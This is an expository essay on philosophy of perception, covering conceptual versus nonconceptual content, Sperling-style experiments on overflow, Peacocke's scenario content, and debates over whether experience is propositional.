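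Peacocke nevertheless agrees with McDowell that an animal may not think of the world as objective. Suppose an animal can find out whether three posts are in a straight line only by looking at them and remembering where they are. A child who can't tell by looking might hold a ruler against them. The child understands that there can be other ways to find out the same thing, and so thinks of the posts as being in line or not, however anyone finds out. The animal lacks this understanding, but its perceptions can still be correct or incorrect about an objective world, and Peacocke thinks this is enough for them to share some of their content with ours.

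Adults also act on reasons that they can't state. *Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension* (Cahen 2010) describes a sergeant in Mosul who suddenly feels uneasy and orders his platoon to halt, moments before a bomb explodes in a nearby car. He can say only that something seemed off, but his decisions of this kind are right much more often than chance. Cahen also mentions a person who knows nothing about volcanoes and takes the sight of one erupting as a reason to run. This person might still have concepts such as FIRE and MOUNTAIN, so the case doesn't refute McDowell. But both cases count against the demand that we be able to explain our reasons.

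Cahen thinks the debate arises because three claims are each plausible but can't all be true: some perceptions give us reasons, only beliefs give us reasons, and no perception is a belief. Cahen would give up the second claim, but argues in *Nonconceptual apprehension and the reason-giving character of perception* (2019) that philosophers have underestimated how hard this is. We have to show that Pia's judgement is reasonable and also explain how her experience makes it seem reasonable to *her*. Whether Peacocke has done this depends on whether being willing to make a judgement amounts to finding it reasonable.

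In a later work, *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne argues that some perceptions are beliefs. Simple animals gain knowledge by perceiving, and knowledge requires belief. These animals never doubt their senses, so separating perceiving from believing would not have helped them, and humans probably inherited the same arrangement. The obvious objection is that we don't believe an illusion once we know it is one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Byrne replies that this person may believe both that the lines are equal and that they are unequal, but stop the second belief from guiding her behaviour. The second belief would resemble a delusion, which can persist despite all the evidence.

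Since belief requires concepts, Byrne concludes that all perception does too, even in bees, which can learn to fly through mazes and to tell two objects from three. This gives McDowell little support, because Byrne requires less for having a concept than McDowell does. For Byrne, having the concept DOG just means being able to have beliefs about dogs as such, and a creature can have beliefs without being able to ask whether they are reasonable. Byrne also doubts that all perceptual knowledge rests on evidence. If you see a dark spot moving, you know that it is moving, but it is hard to say what your evidence is. You might say that it appears to be moving, but then we can ask what your evidence is for that. If some knowledge needs no evidence, experience might give us knowledge without first giving us reasons, which would undermine the first premise of McDowell's argument.

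### McDowell's change of mind

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell withdrew two assumptions he had made in *Mind and World*. The first was that if experience is conceptual, it must have propositional content, as judgements do. The second was that the content of an experience must include everything we can know from it without inference. On his revised view, if Pia can tell at a glance that a cup is Tom's, her experience need not present it as Tom's.

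His earlier view drew on Wittgenstein's idea that the world consists of facts, not things. On this view, when Pia looks at the cup, she takes in the fact that it is red. *Seeing that* something is so does seem to be an attitude to a proposition, as Heck observes about seeing that a cup is yellow. But *McDowell and the Propositionality of Perceptual Content Thesis* points out that many people will find this puzzling as a view of perception in general. When we look around a room, we seem to see a desk, its colour and the things on it, rather than a series of facts.

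*McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* (Browning 2019) attributes McDowell's change of view largely to criticism from Charles Travis, who denies that experience represents things as being so at all. McDowell now says that experience has "intuitional" content and judgement has "discursive" content. "Intuition" here is Kant's term for having something present to the senses. McDowell still considers intuitional content conceptual, because Pia can pick out any aspect of it and use it in a judgement. If she sees the red cup beside the plate, she can judge that it is red or that it is beside the plate, but she makes neither claim just by seeing it.

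So McDowell now accepts the concept claim about experience without holding that experience has the kind of content a sentence expresses. This creates a difficulty for his argument about reasons. One content can imply another, or make it probable, only if both can be true. If Pia's experience has no such content, it can't imply that the cup is red, so it must give her a reason in some other way, presumably by putting the cup in plain view. But then it is less clear why what she has in view must be conceptual. McDowell could say that nothing else could become the content of a judgement, but Peacocke's example of the tile suggests that a judgement can be rational even if its content isn't already in the experience. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues that McDowell should have kept his original view.

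Even the original view did not imply that experience has a sentence-like format. Byrne describes a version of conceptualism that would imply this: if there is a language of thought, its sentences might be in an "experience box" as well as a belief box. But he adds that McDowell would not accept this formulation. A conceptualist can also allow that part of experience is not conceptual. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, hold that perception involves both concepts and mental qualities, which represent basic properties of things in a different way from concepts. On a view like theirs, Pia's experience of the wall could include the concept BLUE and a quality that represents the wall's colour without being like a word.

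## How rich is visual experience, and does richness rule out sentences?

When Pia glances at her kitchen table, she seems to see a red cup, a chip on its rim, a white plate and the grain of the wood all at once. If someone then covered the table and asked her what was on it, she could describe much less than she seemed to see. Many people feel that seeing therefore can't be much like having a sentence in mind. This thought is about how much content experience has, whereas McDowell and his critics disagreed about what kind of content it has. To assess the thought, we need to know whether Pia really sees as much as she thinks, and whether a state with so much content could still be encoded like a sentence.

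### A photograph of a cup

The American philosopher Fred Dretske made the contrast precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Suppose a reliable friend leaves Pia a note that reads "The cup is red." She can learn from the note that the cup is red, and therefore coloured, but not which shade of red it is or whether there is coffee in it. She could also learn that the cup is red from a colour photograph, but the photograph would have to show a particular shade, and it would usually show the cup's shape and the chip on its rim too.

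Dretske says that the note carries the information that the cup is red in digital form, and that the photograph carries it in analog form. More exactly, a signal carries the information that something is F in digital form if everything it carries about that thing already follows from its being F. If it carries anything more specific, it carries the information that the thing is F in analog form. (Engineers use the words differently. They call a signal analog if it varies continuously, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer.)

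On Dretske's view, the senses deliver information in analog form, and forming a belief converts a small part of it to digital form. The conversion works by losing information. For example, a device connected to a car's speedometer might play a low note at any speed under 15 miles an hour and a higher note from 15 to 24. It can be said to classify speeds because it plays the same note at 16 and 23, even though the needle distinguishes them. Similarly, Pia can judge that the cup is red only because she can ignore the differences between its shade and other reds.

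Sentences and pictures can both carry information in analog and digital form, and Dretske accepted that every signal does. The sentence "The cup is scarlet" carries the information that the cup is red in analog form, because it also carries the more specific information that the cup is scarlet. A photograph carries one piece of information in digital form, namely everything it shows, taken together. If Dretske is right about the senses, what Pia sees is more specific than what she goes on to believe, but her perception might still have the same format as her belief.

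### Nine symbols out of twelve

People shown very brief displays in experiments had long insisted that they saw more than they could remember afterwards. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, found a way to test this. He showed five people cards with up to twelve letters and numbers for 50 milliseconds. When he asked them to write down everything, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average, and it made little difference whether the card had six symbols or twelve. Showing the letters for half a second didn't help.

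Then he asked for only one row. The fullest card had three rows of four, and a high, middle or low tone indicated which row to write down. The tone came just after the card had disappeared and viewers couldn't predict it, so each row was a random sample of what they had available, much as a few exam questions sample what a student knows. On average, they got about three of the four symbols right. To estimate how many were available in total, Sperling multiplied the average number correct in a row by the number of rows:

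3.03 × 3 ≈ 9.1

So just after the card vanished, viewers had about nine of the twelve symbols available, more than twice as many as they could write down when he asked for all of them. When the tone came a second later, they got only 38% of the row right, which means they had about 4.6 of the twelve available.

As *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* points out, researchers who multiply in this way usually assume that viewers treat the rows alike. But Sperling noticed that when the tone came late, some viewers began to guess which tone was coming, or favoured the top row. He called for each row equally often, however, so a viewer who did better on a favoured row should have done worse on the others. A more serious limitation is that the effect does not appear with every kind of material. The same paper's three experiments found no advantage for partial reports.

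Symbols that fade within a second might be little more than an afterimage. Rogier Landman and colleagues used a longer gap in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003). They showed people a display of rectangles, then a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then the display again, and asked whether one of the rectangles had changed its orientation. A cue pointing to the rectangle that might change helped if it appeared during the gap, even late, but not if it appeared afterwards. The researchers concluded that a large representation survives the gap until the new display overwrites it. In another experiment they cued the wrong rectangle first and then the right one. This did not make people less accurate, so attending to one rectangle had not erased the representation of the others.

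In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, Block reports later experiments of this type at the University of Amsterdam, with eight items in the display. People had seven items available when the cue came one second after the display vanished, six after two and a half seconds, and five after four seconds. If the cue came only with the second display, they had four.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) call the store responsible for this "fragile visual short-term memory", because a new pattern in the same place destroys it but a flash of light does not. They also tested whether it was just an afterimage. The eye's rods keep firing for a while after a display has gone, but they are colour-blind, so the researchers used a red and grey display that the rods could not pick up. After a second or more, people did as well with it as with a black and white one, so their memory could not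 have depended on the rods.

### Does consciousness overflow?

Block thinks these results show that we consciously experience more than we can hold in working memory and report, which he calls overflow. Working memory is the store that keeps a few things in mind while we think or talk about them. His argument, applied to Sperling's cards, is roughly this:

1. Just after the symbols vanish, viewers have specific information about most of them (Block puts the number at about 10.5 out of twelve).
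2. This information is conscious, since viewers say they see all or nearly all of the symbols.
3. Working memory holds only about four items.
4. So viewers consciously experience more than they can hold in working memory.

On Block's view, a viewer could report any of the symbols, just not all of them. Similarly, not everybody can win the lottery, but it doesn't follow that there is anybody who can't. The limit of four doesn't come from language, since monkeys show it too. If a monkey watches someone put three pieces of apple in one bucket and four in another, one at a time, it reliably goes to the bucket with four. If the numbers are three and eight, it chooses at random.

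Most critics attack the second premise. Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, agrees that the brain registers what most of the letters are, but denies that viewers must be conscious of this. They might experience only rows of letter-like shapes until the tone draws their attention to one row and they become conscious of which letters it contained. The letters have already gone by then, but Phillips thinks that what happens just after a display can help determine how we experience it.

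Sid Kouider and colleagues found some evidence that viewers see the other rows less well than they think. When a row contained a rotated or flipped R and the tone cued a different row, viewers sometimes said afterwards that they had seen a normal R. Block replies that such errors occurred only 10–15% of the time. The experimenters had also used faint letters followed by a mask, a pattern that makes a display harder to see. Viewers recalled only 1.47 letters from a row of four, equivalent to 4.4 in the whole array, so there was hardly any surplus to explain.

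Block also doubts that unconscious memory is good enough to account for the results. In one experiment, people compared the tilt of a grid with that of a second grid shown a few seconds later. Those who said they hadn't seen the first grid at all were right only slightly more than 55% of the time. But the experimenters had masked that grid to make it hard to see, whereas Sperling's letters were clear while they lasted, so an unconscious trace of them might be much stronger. In 2014, Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues reported that people can judge their own accuracy as well for items in the early store as for items in working memory, which would be surprising if they were guessing from unconscious information. Yet if they made these judgements after the cue, Phillips could say that the item had become conscious by then.

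### Eighteen colours and one bit

Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014), in *We See More Than We Can Report*, tried to avoid the limits on report by asking about all the extra items at once. They showed people 24 coloured letters in four rows of six. A cue beforehand marked the row to concentrate on, and afterwards people had to recall one letter from it. In some blocks they also had to say whether the colours in the other three rows were diverse or similar. Diverse colours came from the whole colour wheel, and similar ones from about a third of it. People could judge this without getting any worse at recalling letters.

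The answer "diverse" or "similar" takes only one bit of memory, but Bronfman and colleagues argue that the brain must register the colours of the individual letters to work it out. In their simulations, random noise in the individual colours impaired judgements of diversity much more than judgements of average colour. They also think people must be conscious of the individual colours. When they made the letters harder to see, people judged diversity no better than chance when they rated the letters least visible, but were right about 80% of the time when they rated them most visible.

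Phillips accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that the brain registers the colours one by one and turns them into a summary, but he thinks people may be conscious only of the summary. They would experience letter-like shapes in many colours without experiencing any particular shape as cyan or orange. His view also predicts the visibility results, because a mask that disrupts the unconscious registration of the colours will disrupt the summary too. *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements* cites several studies in which people judged an average accurately without conscious access to the individual items. Usher, Bronfman and colleagues, who defend a "mild" version of overflow, acknowledge in *Consciousness without report* (2018) that the earlier data can be interpreted in two ways.

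Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, replicated this result in central vision but found that people judged color diversity less well in parts of the periphery they paid little attention to. Their confidence ratings showed that they knew they were doing worse.

### Hundreds of Marilyns

Dennett has long argued that the brain can get by with much less than we suppose. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he imagines walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. You would see almost at once that they were all Marilyns. But people see fine detail only where they look directly, and their eyes move just a few times a second, so you could have checked only a few of the portraits. Out of the corner of your eye, you could hardly tell a Marilyn from a blob of the same shape. Dennett thinks that your brain identifies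 a few portraits, finds no sign that the others differ, and concludes that the rest are Marilyns too, so it doesn't need to make hundreds of copies.

This seems right about the wallpaper, but Block's argument doesn't need hundreds of Marilyns. It only needs about ten letters.

Experiments on change blindness are more directly relevant. Typically, two versions of a picture alternate with a brief blank between them, and viewers have to find the difference. *Change Blindness* describes a picture of a statue in front of a wall that is lower in one version. People take over 40 alternations, on average, to notice. One explanation is that they never saw how high the wall was. Block's is that they saw it each time but didn't conceptualize it in a way that let them compare the two pictures. Their failure to notice is consistent with both explanations.

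Anyone who thinks visual experience is sparse still has to explain why it seems so rich. Michael Cohen, Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher suggested in "What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?" (2016) that we see a few things in detail and perceive the rest through summary statistics, such as the average size of a group of objects or the overall texture of a hedge. Pia might see that a shelf is full of mostly brown books without seeing the colour of each one. Her impression of a full shelf would then be accurate, even though she experiences far less than she might think.

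Summaries can be detailed, however. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that vision computes a large number of statistics across the whole visual field, whatever it contains, rather than just a few averages for groups of similar items. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that people's explicit reports of such summaries underestimate what they have registered. In *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, people who had briefly seen a set of colours could report how often any given colour had occurred. To do this from a sample of the items, they would have had to hold 20–35 objects in working memory and count them precisely.

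"The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision" (2020), by Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson, provides striking evidence that visual experience is sparse. Participants looked around filmed scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, while the experimenters turned everything grey except the area around the point where each participant was looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the participants didn't notice that the rest was grey.

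This suggests that these people weren't experiencing colour in the periphery to begin with. *An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that this inference assumes people don't experience what they fail to notice. They may have experienced the colours and then the grey without noticing the change. This is possible, but if someone can lose most of the colour in their visual experience without noticing, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that experience is *not* rich. The objection also weakens Block's second premise, which relied on what people say about their own experience.

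### "I didn't notice anything"

Researchers have also drawn conclusions about experience from inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to report something else in plain view. In a famous study, about half the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. The usual interpretation is that they didn't see her at all.

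Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this interpretation on some 25,000 people. In their first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared with the cross, off to one side. When asked, 28.6% said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told these participants that a line had appeared and asked which side it was on. If they had seen nothing, about half should have answered correctly, but 63.6% did. That could happen if about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if all of them had a faint idea. In a larger experiment, even those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

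In the last experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape still identified its colour and form slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on. The effect for colour was very small, equivalent to about 52% correct for an unbiased observer.

The experimenters also asked some people whether they had noticed anything when there was nothing to notice. This allowed them to separate how well people detect something from how willing they are to say so. With a shape on the screen, 71% said yes, and without one, about 7.3% did (after a small statistical correction). The standard measure of bias converts each proportion into a score, *z*, on a bell curve and takes minus half the sum:

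*c* = −½[*z*(0.71) + *z*(0.073)] = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

An unbiased group would score zero. A positive score means that people lean towards saying no, perhaps because they are unsure what they saw or don't want the experimenter to think they were neglecting the main task.

So we can't infer from "I didn't notice anything" that a person saw nothing, and one of the main arguments for sparse experience is weaker than it looked. But this gives little support to overflow, because the participants could report something about the line once someone asked the right question, so the information was available to them. Their success also doesn't show that they were conscious of it, since people with blindsight guess better than chance too. Nartker and colleagues, who include Phillips, say only that their results are consistent with some awareness of the line.

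### What would richness prove?

If Block is right, Sperling's viewers were conscious of about ten symbols at once, which is more than working memory can hold but few enough to list in a sentence. Sperling calculated that viewers had 40.6 bits available from the fullest card, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. All twelve of its symbols would fit on half a line of print. The viewers couldn't list them all because they forgot most of them too quickly. From Sperling's totals we can therefore infer a limit on memory and report, but not whether the fast-fading store contains a picture of the symbols or a list.

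A full description of a kitchen table would take far more than twelve symbols, but the amount of information in a representation doesn't determine whether it is a sentence or a picture. Camp granted that an enormous sentence could carry enough information to rebuild a photograph. A digital camera's files come close to this, storing three numbers for the colour of each tiny square, or 36 million numbers for a picture with twelve million squares. Some pictures, such as the figure on a lavatory door, carry much less information than a page of a novel.

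A better argument is that storing a glance as a list of 36 million entries would take more resources than a brain has. This depends on how much of a brain's resources inner symbols would use, which nobody knows. The list can also be shorter if the scene is repetitive. One description of Marilyn and an instruction to repeat it would cover most of the wallpaper.

Richness doesn't show that people lack concepts for what they see, either. Sperling's viewers presumably had a concept of every letter and number on the cards, even though they couldn't report them all. The argument from fineness of grain was different, because Pia could look at a single paint card and still have no ready-made concept of its exact shade. Whether someone can report everything she sees is therefore a separate question from whether she has concepts for it.

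Some experiments bear on whether seeing involves concepts. In one of Sperling's later tests, viewers had to report only the letters or only the numbers. Most of the advantage of partial reports disappeared, which suggests that viewers had not yet sorted the symbols into the two kinds, though some later experimenters did find an advantage with such cues. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block 2023) relies on studies of infants. Before they are about eleven months old, babies often show no surprise if a red object goes behind a screen and a green one comes out, though they look longer if the shape changes. Yet they will fix their eyes on a red disc against a green background. Block concludes that they see the colours without using colour concepts. They might still have such concepts, since they can learn to notice the change in two or three training sessions. But if Block is right,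 people can see a colour without using a concept of it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how much babies see at a time.

To identify a representation's format, we need to know how its details are combined, as well as how many there are. In one of Landman's experiments, the late cue still worked when either the size or the orientation of a rectangle might change, so people must have remembered both. Block takes this to suggest that the representation is something like an image. But a list could also record both features, in an entry such as "third rectangle: large, upright".

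An experiment by James Brockmole and colleagues, which Block also cites, is more suggestive. They briefly showed people twelve dots in a five-by-five grid and, after a delay, twelve more that filled all but one of the remaining positions. They then asked which position was empty. With delays of about a second and a half or more, people retained some 90% of the first set. They said they formed an image of it and laid it over the dots on the screen. Twelve separate entries would be too many for working memory, though people might have remembered the dots as a few larger shapes.

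Sparse experience would not prove that seeing is sentence-like either. Perhaps something in the brain works like the sentence "The rest are Marilyns too". But the brain could represent the average colour of a hedge as a single level of activity in a group of neurons, with nothing in it that corresponds to a subject or a predicate.

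## If not by a sentence, how can the content of an experience be specified?

When Pia looks at her kitchen table, she sees a cup at a specific distance and in a specific shade of red. If she has no concepts for that distance and shade, we can't state what she sees with a sentence she would agree to. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposed that we instead describe how the space around her would have to be filled for her experience to be correct. He calls a way of filling that space a scenario.

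### Filling the space around Pia

We start by choosing an origin and axes, which Peacocke takes from the perceiver's body. Let the origin be the middle of Pia's chest, with one axis running to her right, one straight ahead and one upwards. The point (−10, 50, −25) is then 10 centimetres to her left, 50 in front of her and 25 below the middle of her chest. For each point, we say whether there is a surface there and, if so, what colour and texture it has and which way it faces. Here are four of the points for Pia's view of the table:

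| Point (right, ahead, up) | Surface? | Colour | Texture | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 50, −25) | Yes | red27 | glossy | towards Pia |
| (−10, 50, −10) | No | – | – | – |
| (15, 50, −29) | Yes | white | glossy | up |
| (40, 50, −30) | Yes | brown | grained | up |

The first point is on the side of the cup, the third is on the plate and the fourth is on the bare table, but the description doesn't mention cups, plates or tables.

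To find out whether Pia's experience is correct, we lay the same axes over the real kitchen and compare. Eyesight isn't perfectly exact, so the content of her experience is the set of all ways of filling the space that are compatible with how things look to her. Suppose the set includes every position for the near side of the cup from 48 to 52 centimetres in front of her. Her experience is correct if the near side is really at 51 centimetres, and slightly wrong if it is at 53. The set can also leave something open altogether. Pia can't see behind the cup, so the set includes some ways of filling the space that put a spoon there and others that don't.

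The sharp boundary at 52 centimetres looks artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* mentions philosophers who think that some experiences come in degrees that match degrees of uncertainty, as when you can't tell whether you are hearing a coyote or a baby. They conclude that such experiences are neither accurate nor inaccurate. But an experience's content could give more weight to some ways of filling the space than to others, and we could count the experience as more accurate the more weight it gives to the way the space is actually filled.

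The centimetres belong to our description, not to Pia's experience. In inches, the first point would be about (−3.9, 19.7, −9.8), but the scenario would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a separate argument for nonconceptual content: we see things at definite distances, but not in any particular unit.

The axes matter because Pia sees where things are in relation to her own body. Suppose she turns her chest 30 degrees to the right but keeps her eyes on the cup. The point on the side of the cup was 10 centimetres to her left and 50 ahead. Its new position is:

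right: −10 × cos 30° − 50 × sin 30° ≈ −34

ahead: −10 × sin 30° + 50 × cos 30° ≈ 38

The cup is as far away as before, but she now experiences it as being well to her left and would have to reach for it differently.

Peacocke thinks a very long list of propositions couldn't replace the scenario, because the list would depend on scenarios for its meaning. We would have to say "that far away, in that direction" and explain which distance and direction we meant. He also thinks using a list would prevent us from explaining how Pia thinks of herself in the first person. The scenario has her body at its centre but contains no description of her, so she doesn't need to work out which person in the kitchen she is before she reaches for the cup.

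At first, Peacocke denied that a creature with no concepts could have states with nonconceptual content. Bermúdez argued that it could, and that such content helps explain what animals without language do. Peacocke later accepted this.

### The tile on the wall

Scenarios leave out the difference between seeing Mach's tile as a square and seeing it as a regular diamond. Suppose the tile hangs on the wall with one corner pointing down, so that its corners are at (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10), measured from its middle. Each point on the tile has the same colour, texture and orientation whichever way Pia sees it, so the scenario is the same.

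This matters because SQUARE and REGULAR DIAMOND are different concepts. Peacocke counts two concepts as different if someone could rationally make a judgement using one without making the corresponding judgement using the other. A person could rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond. If Pia's experience had only scenario content, we couldn't explain why seeing the tile one way gives her a reason to call it square, while seeing it the other way gives her a reason to call it a diamond.

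Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content, which consists of what he calls protopropositions. A protoproposition contains one or more things together with a property or relation, and it is true if the things have that property or stand in that relation. When Pia sees the tile as a diamond, the content of her experience includes

<the tile, the line from (0, 10) to (0, −10), symmetrical about>

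and when she sees it as a square, the content includes

<the tile, the line from (5, 5) to (−5, −5), symmetrical about>

The first line joins two corners and the second joins the midpoints of two sides. Pia can have either experience without a concept of symmetry, because a protoproposition contains the relation itself and not a concept of it. In this respect it resembles a proposition as Russell understood it.

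Peacocke finds similar cases in hearing. If someone plays middle C and the F sharp above it together, a listener can hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even if she knows no music theory. But not every "way" of representing something is part of the content. The way a shape looks is part of it, because it helps to determine what would make the experience correct. A person can also think of next Thursday with trepidation, but the trepidation doesn't help to determine which day she has in mind.

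### Can an experience be true?

If propositions were just sets of possible worlds, a scenario would almost be a proposition, since we would only need to mark Pia's position in each world. Protopropositions look propositional even on a finer notion of content. *Perception as a propositional attitude* (Kalpokas 2020) argues that Peacocke therefore faces a dilemma. A scenario by itself can't give Pia a reason for a belief, because it doesn't represent anything *as* having a property. Protopropositions might give her a reason, but they have the form "*a* is P", as ordinary propositions do. Kalpokas credits both points to *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given* (Castellano 2018). The dilemma isn't serious for Peacocke, because he wants to show that perceptual content is nonconceptual, not that it is never propositional, and a protoproposition can be true or false without containing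 any concepts.

Tim Crane denies that perceptual content is propositional. In *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, he accepts that experiences represent the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, but he doesn't think it follows that they can be true or false. His main reason is that accuracy comes in degrees and truth doesn't.

Kalpokas replies that an experience can have many propositions as its content, and that its degree of accuracy depends on how many of them are true. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, you correctly see that there are two lines and incorrectly see them as unequal in length, so your experience is partly accurate. This reply works for the illusion but not for the photograph with a slight orange cast. Every colour in it is slightly wrong, so all the propositions about exact shades are false, yet the photograph is nearly accurate.

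Kalpokas has a better reply to this sort of case. If a table is light brown, "The table is dark brown" is less inaccurate than "The table is black", though both are false. So something can be true or false and also more or less accurate, and experiences could have propositional content even though their accuracy comes in degrees.

Crane's other argument is that propositions can be negated and joined with "or", while pictures can't, and that experiences are like pictures in this respect. No photograph means just that the cup is *not* on the table. Alex Grzankowski answers in *Pictures Have Propositional Content* that arguments of this type fail, and Kalpokas applies one of his points to experience. If a picture can't negate anything, it follows only that its content can't be a negative proposition. Its content could still be a positive one, such as the proposition that the cup is red.

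Kalpokas adds that we do negate what we see when we say "Things are not as they appear!" This argument is less convincing, because the sentence negates a proposition *about* the experience, namely that things are as it represents them. We can also say "Things are not as that map shows", but we can't infer from this what kind of content the map has.

Crane argues that experience needn't have propositional content just because we can always put what we see into a sentence, since a sentence can describe a content without being that content. We can describe in a sentence how Napoleon thought of Josephine, but it doesn't follow that what he loved was a proposition. Kalpokas objects that any sentence would distort a content that wasn't propositional, because it would add a predicate where there was none. That can't be right in general. "The chair is wooden" has a subject and a predicate, but it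 doesn't misdescribe the chair as having them. Similarly, we described Pia's scenario with sentences and numbers without turning it into a sentence.

Kalpokas is more convincing when he says that even if Crane's arguments succeed, they only undermine two reasons for thinking that experience has propositional content, and don't show that it has some other kind. He also argues directly that experience has propositional content. Suppose Pia sees that a cup is white and comes to believe that it is white. If her experience and her belief have the same content, then the belief must be true if the content of the experience is true. Kalpokas says that a content that can't be true couldn't guarantee the truth of the belief in this way.

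But correctness can serve the same purpose. If the kitchen is as Pia's scenario represents it, there is a white surface where she sees the cup, and her belief about its colour is true. The argument needs a guarantee that the belief is true if the experience is correct, and Peacocke requires this for concepts like SQUARE.

### "That red sphere"

Tyler Burge proposes, most fully in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that the content of perception has the form of a noun phrase, such as "that red sphere", and not of a sentence, such as "that is a red sphere". "That" corresponds to the part of the content that picks out a particular thing, and "red" and "sphere" to the properties we see it as having. McDowell came to describe the content of experience with similar phrases, such as "this red cube", but unlike Burge he takes this content to be conceptual.

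Kalpokas objects to McDowell that "this red cube" is only part of a content. It is neither true nor false, so it can't count in favour of judging that the cube is red. If this is right, it is a problem for Burge too. But something can be wrong without being a sentence. A museum label that reads "Roman coin, second century" is wrong if the coin is Greek. (One could say that the label is short for a sentence, but then one could say the same of the noun phrase.)

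To see whether Burge's distinction makes any difference, suppose that Pia seems to see a red sphere in front of her. There are at least four possibilities:

| What is in front of her | "That red sphere" | "That is a red sphere" |
|---|---|---|
| A red sphere | Accurate | True |
| An orange sphere | Picks out the ball but gets its colour wrong | False |
| A red egg | Picks out the egg but gets its shape wrong | False |
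| Nothing | Picks out nothing | Not true |

The phrase is accurate exactly when the sentence is true, so we can't choose between them by asking when Pia's experience is correct. They differ in what she can do with the content. With the sentence, she can keep "that" and deny the rest, by thinking "That is not a red sphere." She can't do this with the noun phrase, since "not that red sphere" isn't something a person can be right or wrong about. In the thought "That red sphere is heavy", the word "heavy" doesn't help pick out the ball. Burge thinks that only propositional thought can attribute a property without using it to pick something out.

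Burge's proposal explains how a bee could see a flower as yellow even if it couldn't think that a flower is *not* yellow, or wonder what would follow if it were. On this proposal, Crane's observation that we can't negate experiences is a fact about the form of perceptual content, even if it doesn't settle whether an experience could be true.

The proposal would face a problem if people could see that something is absent. Suppose Pia opens the fridge and finds no milk. If her experience itself had the content that there is no milk, that content would include a negation, which no phrase like "that red sphere" could express. Burge could reply that Pia sees an empty shelf and *judges* that there is no milk. This is plausible, because someone looking for cheese might see the same shelf in the same way without thinking about milk.

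### Is there an attitude in seeing?

The claim that perception is a propositional attitude is about the attitude as well as the content. In *Defending (Perceptual) Attitudes*, Martinis (2024) defends the tripartite view, on which a mental state consists of a subject, an attitude and a content. The attitude makes the state a case of seeing rather than, say, hearing or hoping. Michelle Montague (2022) defends the dual view, on which a mental state consists of only a subject and a content.

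Crane gives an example that seems to support the tripartite view. You can see an aeroplane overhead or hear it, and the difference seems to lie partly in how you are aware of the aeroplane, not just in what you are aware of. Montague thinks the whole difference is in the content. On her view, visual experiences share a distinctive feel, that of seeing colours and shapes, and this feel determines what they represent. She thinks that once we have described the content fully, there is nothing left for an attitude to explain.

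Martinis considers someone who looks at a red ball while handling it. Since seeing and touching feel different, Montague has to say that seen roundness and felt roundness are different contents. Yet the person seems to see and feel the same roundness. Montague allows that both experiences also represent a neutral, geometrical roundness. Martinis replies that we don't seem to perceive this roundness in addition to the other two. We also don't seem to infer that the seen and felt shapes are the same, as we might infer that it is cold outside from what we see through a window. If the brain works out that they are the same before we have the experience, the experience presents a single property, which Montague denies.

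Scenario content offers the dual view a solution. Sight and touch can both represent a curved surface at the same points around the body, and this shared content doesn't require the concept ROUND. Sight would also represent a colour, and touch would also represent warmth and hardness. Montague would have to give up the idea that sight and touch never represent shape in the same way, but she could still do without attitudes.

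Martinis's other objection is harder to answer. If Pia looks at a red ball, then closes her eyes and pictures it, her two experiences are of the same object but clearly differ. Montague can't explain the difference by saying that the imagined ball is faint, because a ball seen in dim light can be faint too. She could say that Pia sees the ball as real and imagines it as unreal. Martinis answers that seeing the ball would then have the same content as *believing* that there is a red ball there, and that Montague has not explained how those two would differ.

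There is also a simpler problem. Pia can imagine that there is a real ball in the garden, and she makes no mistake if the garden is empty, even though "real" is part of what she imagines. If she seemed to *see* a ball there, her experience would be wrong. Adding more to the content doesn't seem to explain this difference, which is a good reason to think that seeing involves an attitude.

Martinis borrows an idea from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who thought that attitude and content are two aspects of a single mental event and that neither can exist without the other. Husserl compared them to the direction and acceleration of a moving object. On this view, Pia's attitude need not be a relation between her and a separate, abstract proposition, so seeing can involve an attitude even if Crane is right that its content isn't a proposition.

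### Seeing without content

Charles Travis and Bill Brewer deny that experience represents anything. Brewer had defended McDowell's view, but since 2006 he has argued that seeing something is, most basically, a relation to the thing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "content". The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are what it reports. Most philosophers think that experiences have content in the newspaper's sense. Travis thinks that seeing only presents us with part of our surroundings, and our surroundings, such as a lawn chair, can't be accurate or inaccurate. On this view, if you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and wrongly take them to be lovers, the mistake is in how you took what you saw.

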